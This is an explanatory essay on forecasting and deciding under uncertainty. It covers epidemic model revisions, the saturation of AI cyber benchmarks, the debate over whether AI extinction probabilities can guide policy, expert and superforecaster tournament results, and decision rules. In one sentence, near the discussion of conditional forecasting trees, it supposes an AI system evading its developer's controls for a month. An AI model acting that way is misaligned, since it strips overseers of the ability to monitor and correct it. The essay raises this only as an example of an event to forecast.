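The verdict also depends on how many patients health workers isolated, which nobody measured well. In *Notes from the Field*, a CDC report on the response, Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) had no current figure, only one of 15% to 20% from July, which they define inconsistently. Their text describes it as the share of new patients who were already known contacts, but a note to their table describes it as the share isolated within 24 hours.

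If the estimates of undercounting are right and health workers found only 30% to 40% of cases, they isolated at most 40%, and probably far fewer, because they can't isolate patients they never find. Kabasele and colleagues report that 59% of confirmed deaths happened outside Ebola treatment units. According to *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026), an Africa CDC official put the figure at 97% for one week in August. Conditions were therefore between the 20% and 50% scenarios, and probably nearer to 20%.

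In the 20% scenario, 15% of the simulated outbreaks stayed below 10,000 cases and another 20% ended between 10,000 and 20,000. An outcome of 10,000 to 15,000 is on the low side but does not discredit the model. Someone who compares the 5,514 confirmed cases with the headline figure of 20,000 will think the CDC was wrong by a factor of almost four.

Later counts add a little more:

| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
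|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The figures come from WHO's regular bulletins, beginning with *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Counting three months from the day of publication instead of 24 May makes little difference, since WHO had still recorded fewer than 7,000 cases in early September. Confirmed deaths passed 4,000 around the end of that month. If real cases stayed at two to three times the confirmed number, they passed 20,000 some time between early September and late October. The CDC's headline outcome would then have occurred two to ten weeks late.

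Growth had also slowed. Confirmed cases almost tripled in the six weeks before 26 August, then took 12 weeks to double. Since then Congo has added roughly 60 to 80 cases a day, which suggests an R close to 1, not 2. This is not conclusive, because limited testing capacity would also produce a steady daily count.

The warning may have helped to slow the outbreak, but the mechanism check gives little support for this in the first three months. In August, health workers were identifying about 11 contacts per patient, against a target of at least 20, and only 49% of affected health zones had a safe burial team. Most of the urgent action the CDC had called for had not happened. An overestimated R0 or people's own caution would better explain why cases fell short of the projection. By November, WHO was reporting that the response had expanded significantly, so the response may have contributed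 to the slower growth in the autumn.

### Changing the weights on models

In Bayesian model averaging, each new result changes the weights on the competing models by this rule:

new weight = old weight × probability the model gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%

If two models start with weights of 50% each and the data are three times as likely under one of them, the weights become 75% and 25%. A second result that favours the same model by the same ratio changes them to 90% and 10%.

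The Congo outbreak shows how much the reweighting of models depends on the estimated case count. With 20% isolation, the CDC's model gave a 35% chance of fewer than 20,000 cases. A hypothetical rival model with a lower R0 might have given 95%. If the two models start with equal weight, the rival's weight rises to 73% if analysts conclude that there were fewer than 20,000 cases, and falls to 7% if they conclude that there were more. A health ministry should decide how it will estimate the true number of cases before it reweights the models, because otherwise it could choose the estimate that favours the model it prefers.

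The rule also assumes that each new piece of evidence is independent, but one week's cases largely determine the next week's. An analyst who treats ten weekly counts as ten separate tests will become too confident too quickly. Even if both models leave out caution, the rule will eventually give one of them most of the weight.

### Why a projection changes

Revisions tend to embarrass modellers, because readers take them as an admission that the old number was wrong. A projection can change for at least three reasons: new data came in, the policy changed, or the modellers corrected an error. They can show which by making one change at a time and rerunning the model. Here is an invented example:

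| Version | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Original projection | 10,000 |
| With the latest hospital data | 12,000 |
| With schools open instead of closed | 18,000 |
| With a mistake in the incubation period corrected | 15,000 |

A newspaper would report that the projection had risen by half. Most of the increase came from the decision to open schools, which is not evidence about the quality of the model. The correction is evidence of poor modelling, even though it lowered the number. The new data are evidence of poor modelling only if 12,000 was outside the modellers' original range, or if their revisions keep moving in the same direction. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be upwards should raise the estimate now.

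The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) made its revisions harder to separate. In late March 2020 it projected about 81,000 American deaths by the summer. It cut the figure to about 60,000 in early April, then raised it to about 134,000 on 4 May. More than 150,000 people had died by early August.

The April cut mostly reflected new data. The May increase came partly from states lifting restrictions and people moving around more, but IHME had also replaced much of its model. The original version fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, so projected deaths had to fall as fast as they had risen, while actual deaths fell slowly. The new version added a simulation of transmission. Readers who saw the projected total more than double could not tell how much of the increase came from the lifting of restrictions and how much from the change of model.

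Streicher and colleagues complain that some modellers attacked teams for using statistical methods, and cite criticism of IHME as an example. But IHME used its curve to project four months ahead, and Streicher and colleagues recommend such methods mainly for short-term forecasts.

The South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium changed its methods more openly. Its early short-term forecasts were inaccurate. In the second wave it decided not to publish model-based projections and instead built measures for detecting and tracking the wave. By the third wave it had learned enough to publish projections again, using statistical models for the short term and mechanistic models for the longer term.

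Streicher and colleagues credit this history for the consortium's success with Omicron, when South Africa kept its existing restrictions. Tightening them needlessly would have hurt many very poor people. One success is limited evidence for a method, and South Africa also had earlier data on Omicron than almost anyone else. Pausing projections also has a drawback, because ministers still have to plan for the months ahead. But a government is probably better off with no long-range projection for one wave than with one the modellers no longer trust.

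### When AI benchmarks stop being informative

A new AI system can make an old risk estimate obsolete within months, so AI risk models need frequent updates. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can use benchmark scores, results from simulated attacks and reports of real incidents, but that existing methods cannot yet adjust their probabilities as conditions change. SaferAI's cyberattack models, which rely on scores from Cybench and BountyBench, show why updating is hard.

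One problem is saturation, which happens when AI systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark. While a test is still hard, a high score may be three times as likely from a system that would greatly help criminals as from one that wouldn't. An analyst who gave a system a 50% chance of being the dangerous kind would raise that to 75% after seeing a high score. Once almost every new system gets full marks, both kinds are about equally likely to score highly, so the score barely changes the estimate. The risk estimate stops rising because the test has no harder tasks, and a regulator could mistake this for a sign that the danger has levelled off.

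A harder benchmark would restore the information, but the experts' answers refer to tasks in the old one, so the SaferAI team would have to repeat the whole elicitation. Running both benchmarks on the same AI systems before the old one saturates would partly solve this with less work, because analysts could then match scores on one to scores on the other. This matching works only for the range in which the two benchmarks overlap.

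Defenders also change how much risk a benchmark score implies. Suppose the experts judged in 2025 that an AI system with a perfect score would give a ransomware group a 40% chance of getting into a firm's network. If firms then use AI to find and fix half of the weaknesses these groups rely on, the chance may be closer to 20%. Attackers could raise it again by finding new routes. The system's benchmark score would be the same in each case, so the risk model's estimate would stay at 40%.

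The third problem is updating the baseline of harm without AI, because each new year of data comes from a world with more AI. Suppose ransomware would cost a country €100 million a year without AI, and AI raises this to €150 million. A modeller who updates the baseline from the latest incident reports will enter €150 million. Applying the same 50% uplift to that figure gives €225 million, which counts the effect of AI twice. Keeping the old baseline avoids this mistake, but the baseline becomes less realistic as firms, ransoms and defences change for other reasons.

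A developer could instead estimate how much its new system adds to the harm that existing systems make possible. This added harm is easier to measure, and it is reasonable to consider when deciding on a single release. But if each of ten successive systems raises annual damage by 7%, annual damage nearly doubles, even though no single release looks alarming.

AI warnings can also lead people to prevent the projected harm. If a developer's risk model projects a surge in ransomware attacks and the developer restricts access to the system, a year without a surge is weak evidence that the projection was wrong. Systems whose weights anyone can download provide a comparison because their developers can't enforce such restrictions. If equally capable downloadable systems spread and attacks still don't rise, the projection was probably too high, unless defenders also improved.

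The South African example suggests that when a model depends on two saturated benchmarks, its owners could stop publishing damage estimates for new systems until experts have linked a harder test to attackers' chances of success. In the meantime, they could report things they can still observe, such as the number of ransomware attacks and how quickly firms repair known flaws.

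## Whether AI risk probabilities are reliable enough to guide policy

A year of attacks can show whether an estimate of ransomware losses was any good. Nothing similar can test the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they accept extinction forecasts as academic work and as something companies may use privately. They object when governments use them to justify costly rules, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

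1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a disputed belief that they could reasonably reject.
2. If it relies on a probability, someone must be able to explain to a sceptic where the number came from.
3. The explanation can draw on similar past events, on a theory of how the event would happen, or on the judgement of a forecaster with a good track record.
4. AI has never caused anything similar to human extinction, and nor has anything else.
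5. There is no adequate theory of how likely it is.
6. No track record can show that a forecaster is good at estimating it.
7. So governments should not use extinction probabilities to justify costly rules.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute at least one of them.

### No similar past events

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but think that for car insurance the choice of class might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes. Neither is evidence about whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

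The choice of what to count can change an estimate a lot, even when there are good records. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance, over about ten years, of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Adjusting for population, they found 12 years in the past century with that many pandemic deaths, but deaths rose above the threshold only four times. Four new pandemics a century gives a 34% chance of at least one in ten years, while treating the 12 years as separate events would give 72%.

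Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments have to plan for many dangers without a clear reference class, such as nuclear war. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example of its forecasts helping. On 15 December 2021, its users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. This rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February 2022.

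The forecast was useful, but countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and the outcome was known within months. So the example also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasts become less reliable as events become less like earlier ones.

### No theory to calculate from

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will destroy civilisation, even though, as with AI, nobody has seen it happen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer larger ones are. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no one has a comparable theory of either.

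Without a theory, even a lot of data may not help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack fell steadily as the death toll rose. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over 50 years. But the attacks covered only about three factors of ten in deaths, and the trend had to be extended over another seven. The study also found that the trend's slope had varied between 1.5 and 3 over time, a difference that changes the answer about 30-billion-fold over seven factors of ten.

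Some researchers instead break extinction into steps. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses them to roughly estimate the risk of extinction. Suppose there are four ways to survive and extinction happens only if all of them fail. Someone who thinks each has a 30% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets an extinction risk of 0.8%, while someone who says 70% gets 24%. The steps help the two people see where they disagree, but the numbers are still judgements.

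### Guesses in the form of numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting, collected such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They tried for months to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

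| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, a project described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. They learned to summarise the other side's arguments well but still disagreed, largely because of broader differences in worldview.

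How a survey asks the question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. Experts may be harder to sway than the public, but the way a question is asked could affect their answers too.

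Hickman replies that words are even vaguer than numbers, and that people who decline to give a probability still rely on one. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Regulators also rely on unstated probabilities. Suppose a rule would cost €1 billion and halve the chance of a €100 billion disaster. A regulator who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance without the rule is below 2%. However, this only gives an upper limit, and it doesn't make an invented number accurate.

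Writing numbers down makes mistakes easier to find. In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. To be consistent, the sceptic could raise the estimate to at most one in 10,000 after an attack. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the sceptic had only promised to become "much more worried".

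But people also misread numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her 15% estimate of AI doom as techno-optimistic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% will say about 10%, although neither theory of the danger implies that figure. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could come from this kind of averaging or from a steady belief that the risk is near 10%, and a regulator would need to know which.

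Ignorance doesn't justify a middling probability either. The blogger titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and modestly guesses that Yellowstone has a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's guess is about 700 times too high.

### Checking the forecasters

Hickman argues that published forecasts make people accountable. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others can give less weight to that person's claim that AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ordinary forecast scores cannot identify forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks.

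They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this habit affects only one question in a hundred, and costs very little on each. To tell the two forecasters apart, an evaluator needs very roughly this many forecasts:

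forecasts needed ≈ 1 ÷ (average difference in score)²

With a logarithmic score, the average difference is around 0.01², or one in 10,000, so the evaluator needs about 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the average difference is around 0.01³, or one in a million, so the evaluator needs about a trillion forecasts.

An evaluator could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record by looking only at the low forecasts, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating, because that result would have only a 5% chance if 1% were right.

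Forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. A forecaster who is good at estimating rare bankruptcies may know nothing about AI. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions found that forecasting platforms were well calibrated in general but biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to less traditional questions.

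By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants who had been more accurate were no more or less likely to be worried about extinction. Results from more questions might reveal a connection, but for now a regulator can't use these results to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

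### Who underestimated AI progress

Four of the answered questions were about AI achievements. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
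| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but how much better depends on how independent the four results are. If they are independent, the experts assigned the outcomes about 65 times as much probability as the other forecasters did. If all four only reflect AI improving faster than expected, the ratio is closer to 2.5. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because the same advances raised all the scores.

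The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue.

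Forecasters continued to make errors about AI after the tournament. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

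The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

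Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some were his own, so another selection might rank the groups differently. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This matters for risk because harm depends on how people use AI as well as on how it performs on tests.

### From faster progress to greater harm

Errors in forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are evidence about how likely rapid progress is, but not about how dangerous it would be. They therefore do not show that estimates of harm were wrong by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

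The newer panel estimated the danger separately for slow and rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The survey took place in May and June 2026, and the median expert gave these chances of one caused by AI:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If it is rapid |
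|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the last row, the risk by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. Someone who accepts those figures and sees a 20% chance of rapid progress should put the total risk at 3.6%, the average weighted by how likely each case is. If surprising benchmark results raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the total becomes 8.4%. But those results are not evidence of whether 2% and 10% were good estimates.

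The tournament participants' errors about AI progress weaken the case for deferring to one group. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave weight to the tournament's extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had done better than subject experts in earlier research. A regulator who took that advice would have adopted an extinction estimate of 0.38% from the group that went on to make the larger errors about AI progress. Deferring to the experts would not be safe either, because they also underestimated progress and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

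The groups' positions have also changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups expected the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. A new model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

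### Justifying a rule in public

Even a well-informed guess may be a poor reason to restrict what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why they might understate it. Their burden of proof is a reasonable way to decide who has to justify a law, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk, because an estimate has to account for errors in both directions.

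A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk were high. The principle of public justification has a similar gap, because people who would be harmed by an AI disaster could also reasonably reject a decision to let a company take the risk.

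Another reader noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a rule would change the risk, which a single extinction probability does not show. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 5% and thinks there is an even chance that governments will adopt a certain rule. The expert might believe that the risk is 1% with the rule and 9% without it, or 5% either way. The rule would lower the risk by eight percentage points in the first case and not at all in the second.

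Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for policies that reduce uncertainty. It gives no probabilities, but it describes what they regard as the median outcome, which is itself a judgement about probability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they favour resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen effects, over the "false comfort of prediction". *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Institute, extends the case for resilience to cyberattacks and biological risks.

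In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends AI risk probabilities, arguing that a shared set of them helps people discuss why they disagree about policy. This is a more modest use of probabilities than justifying a ban, and it is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say.

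Interpreting forecast probabilities still requires care. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel report originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

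### Extinction and nearer harms

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject all forecasts. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because people can check them and the policies at stake are usually less drastic. Their premises also apply much less to a model of ransomware like SaferAI's than to a single probability of extinction:

| Objection | Extinction caused by AI | Ransomware losses next year |
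|---|---|---|
| No similar events | Applies | Mostly fails: there are many past attacks, though better AI makes them a weaker guide |
| No theory | Applies | Partly applies: the steps of an attack are known, but experts have to estimate how AI changes them |
| No way to check forecasters | Applies | Mostly fails for total losses, but applies in part to the share due to AI |
| Need for public justification | Applies | Applies, but critics can challenge each step |

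This advantage comes from being able to test an estimate's steps or its total against evidence. Breaking the estimate into steps is not enough, since people can do the same with extinction. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assigning a 50% chance of success to each of six stages and multiplying them. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connections between the stages.

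The newer panel's forecasts of cybercrime come closer to this. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026, rising to $46 billion by 2031, if AI progress is slow until 2030. With rapid progress, the median forecasts were $31 billion and $70 billion. Researchers can roughly check these totals against the FBI's figures each year, but those figures don't separate out the losses caused by AI, and they could also change if more or fewer victims report crimes.

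Estimates of nearer harms can still be hard to interpret. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, or about 15% overall. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of catastrophic results by 2030 if current practices continue. Such results included a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%, but if they all depended on the same cause, it could be little more than 10%. A regulator therefore can't tell from the separate figures whether the two groups of experts disagree.

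Questions about nearer-term events can also make arguments about extinction more productive. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks out of the forecasting questions whose answers would tell them most about AI risk. Two people who disagree about extinction might agree that a certain event before 2030, such as an AI system evading its developer's controls for a month, would be much more likely if the pessimist is right. If the pessimist gives it a 40% chance and the optimist 4%, an undecided regulator who sees it happen should multiply the odds that the pessimist is right by ten. If it does not happen, the regulator should divide those odds by only 1.6.

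## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

A pessimist and an optimist whose probability estimates differ tenfold may still want the same policy. Whether they do depends on what the policy costs, how much harm it would prevent and how they compare the possible outcomes. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for making that comparison, some of which don't use probabilities.

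### Four decision rules

Suppose a regulator does not know whether the danger from a new kind of AI system is low, medium or high. The regulator could do nothing, ban such systems, or require tests and restrict any system whose results cross a trigger. These invented losses, in billions of euros, include both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss because of restrictions:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
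|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Testing with a trigger | 10 | 20 | 150 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 |

There are at least four ways to choose:

- Under expected value, the regulator picks the policy with the lowest probability-weighted average loss.
- Under maximin, the regulator looks only at each policy's worst loss and picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest.
- Under minimax regret, the regulator works out how much worse each policy would be than the best policy for each level of danger. This gap is the regret, and the regulator picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
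- Under maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the regulator accepts several sets of probabilities as reasonable, calculates each policy's expected result under every set, and judges the policy by the worst one.

Suppose an optimist gives low, medium and high danger probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while a pessimist gives 60%, 30% and 10%:

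| | Expected loss (optimist) | Expected loss (pessimist) | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 7.6 | 52 | 400 | 300 |
| Testing with a trigger | 12.3 | 27 | 150 | 50 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An optimist who goes by expected value would choose no regulation, and a pessimist would choose testing. A regulator using maximin would choose a ban, and one using minimax regret would choose testing. A regulator using maxmin expected utility would also choose testing if they considered only these two experts, because the worse of the two expected losses is 27 for testing, 52 for no regulation and 100 for a ban.

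The main objection to expected value is that it needs probabilities that people accept. The probabilities of AI risks are disputed, so the choice of expert determines the policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends expected harm as the basis for limits on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it uses illustrative guesses for much of its cyber model, and it reports that the biological evidence is too limited to produce a numerical estimate.

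Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so the regulator in the example would ban the systems even if the chance of high danger were one in a billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine climate science with economics, calls decisions made this way "often too conservative".

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a minister proposes subsidising the systems, which would gain €300 billion if the danger is low but lose €50 billion if it is medium and €500 billion if it is high. Testing would then have a regret of €310 billion when the danger is low, because it misses that gain. The largest regret would be €300 billion for no regulation and €400 billion for both the subsidy and the ban. The regulator would therefore switch from testing to no regulation, although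 the losses from both are the same as before.

Under maxmin expected utility, one extreme expert can decide the outcome. If the regulator also listens to someone who puts the chances of low, medium and high danger at 10%, 20% and 70%, the worst expected loss from testing rises to 110, and a ban becomes the better choice. The regulator therefore has to decide whose probabilities are reasonable, which is much of what the experts disagree about.

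Testing does well in this example partly because the invented numbers are based on tests that work. If tests missed most dangerous systems, so that the loss under testing was €350 billion instead of €150 billion when the danger was high, a ban would be the minimax regret choice.

### When a better estimate is worth buying

For a single safeguard, a simple calculation shows whether a dispute about probability matters. The safeguard is worth buying on average if:

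probability of the harm > cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it would avert

A safeguard that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units breaks even when the probability of that loss is 1%. If experts' estimates of the probability range from 2% to 20%, the safeguard is worth buying under all of them. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, it is worth buying under some but not others. A safeguard that only makes the loss less likely breaks even when it lowers the probability by 1 percentage point.

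The same calculation shows how much to spend on research. Suppose a regulator thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, so without more information the regulator should buy the safeguard. A study that revealed the true figure would change this decision only if the figure was 0.1%. The regulator would then save the 1 unit and accept an expected loss of 0.1, a net gain of 0.9. That result has a 50% chance, so the study is worth at most 0.45 units. If all plausible estimates were between 2% and 20%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because no result could change it.

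If a fifth of the danger falls in the months the study takes, waiting for its result before installing the safeguard adds an expected loss of about 1 unit, more than twice the value of the result. If the safeguard can be removed, the regulator should install it now and remove it later if the study shows it is unnecessary.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) makes a similar argument about jobs. AI could eliminate jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and Tawil thinks governments have reason to start acting without knowing which will happen. However, people who agree that governments should act may still disagree about how, and each measure has its own break-even point.

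The break-even point can be high for drastic measures. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a future with AI agents that match or outperform humans with one limited to narrower AI tools. It estimates that forgoing the agents until 2045 would have to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. If a catastrophe is as bad as losing 100 years of GDP, forgoing the agents would have to cut its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The median expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, so the policy would have to remove between 40% and 93% of that risk. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%, so by their estimate the policy could not break even by removing all of it.

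But someone who considers extinction as bad as losing 1,000 years of GDP needs a cut of only 0.12 to 0.28 points, which is possible even on the superforecasters' figure. The people in this dispute would have to discuss how bad extinction would be as well as how likely it is. RAND's scenarios are stylised and not meant as predictions.

### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Most quantitative advice starts with a prediction and then recommends the best policy for it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty such advice can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. The alternative he helped to develop at RAND, robust decision making, starts with a policy and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*,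 describe a repeating cycle:

1. The people responsible for the decision set goals, list the uncertainties and propose policies.
2. Analysts run a model of each policy hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions under which each policy fails.
4. The decision-makers compare ways of fixing the weaknesses, revise the policies and test them again.

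Here, analysts use the model for exploration. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains that a single run need not be accurate, because analysts learn from how the results change across many plausible runs.

This approach could have helped in the argument over Omicron. The Warwick team projected 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day under Plan B if Omicron was 20% as severe as Delta, with admissions rising in proportion to severity. If hospitals could have coped with 3,000 a day, Plan B would have been safe below about 7% of Delta's severity and would have failed above 20%. Scientists could then have concentrated on evidence about that range, without having to give every scenario a probability. A full analysis would also have varied how much people cut their contacts.

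### A water plan and a river

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not consider climate change. From 2007, RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

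The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain parameters explained the failures, but only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

RAND then tested a version in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. With the same initial investments, this version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose to start with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from planning regular checks and corrections. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. These customers could accept a plan that worked in both wet and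 dry futures without agreeing on which was more likely.

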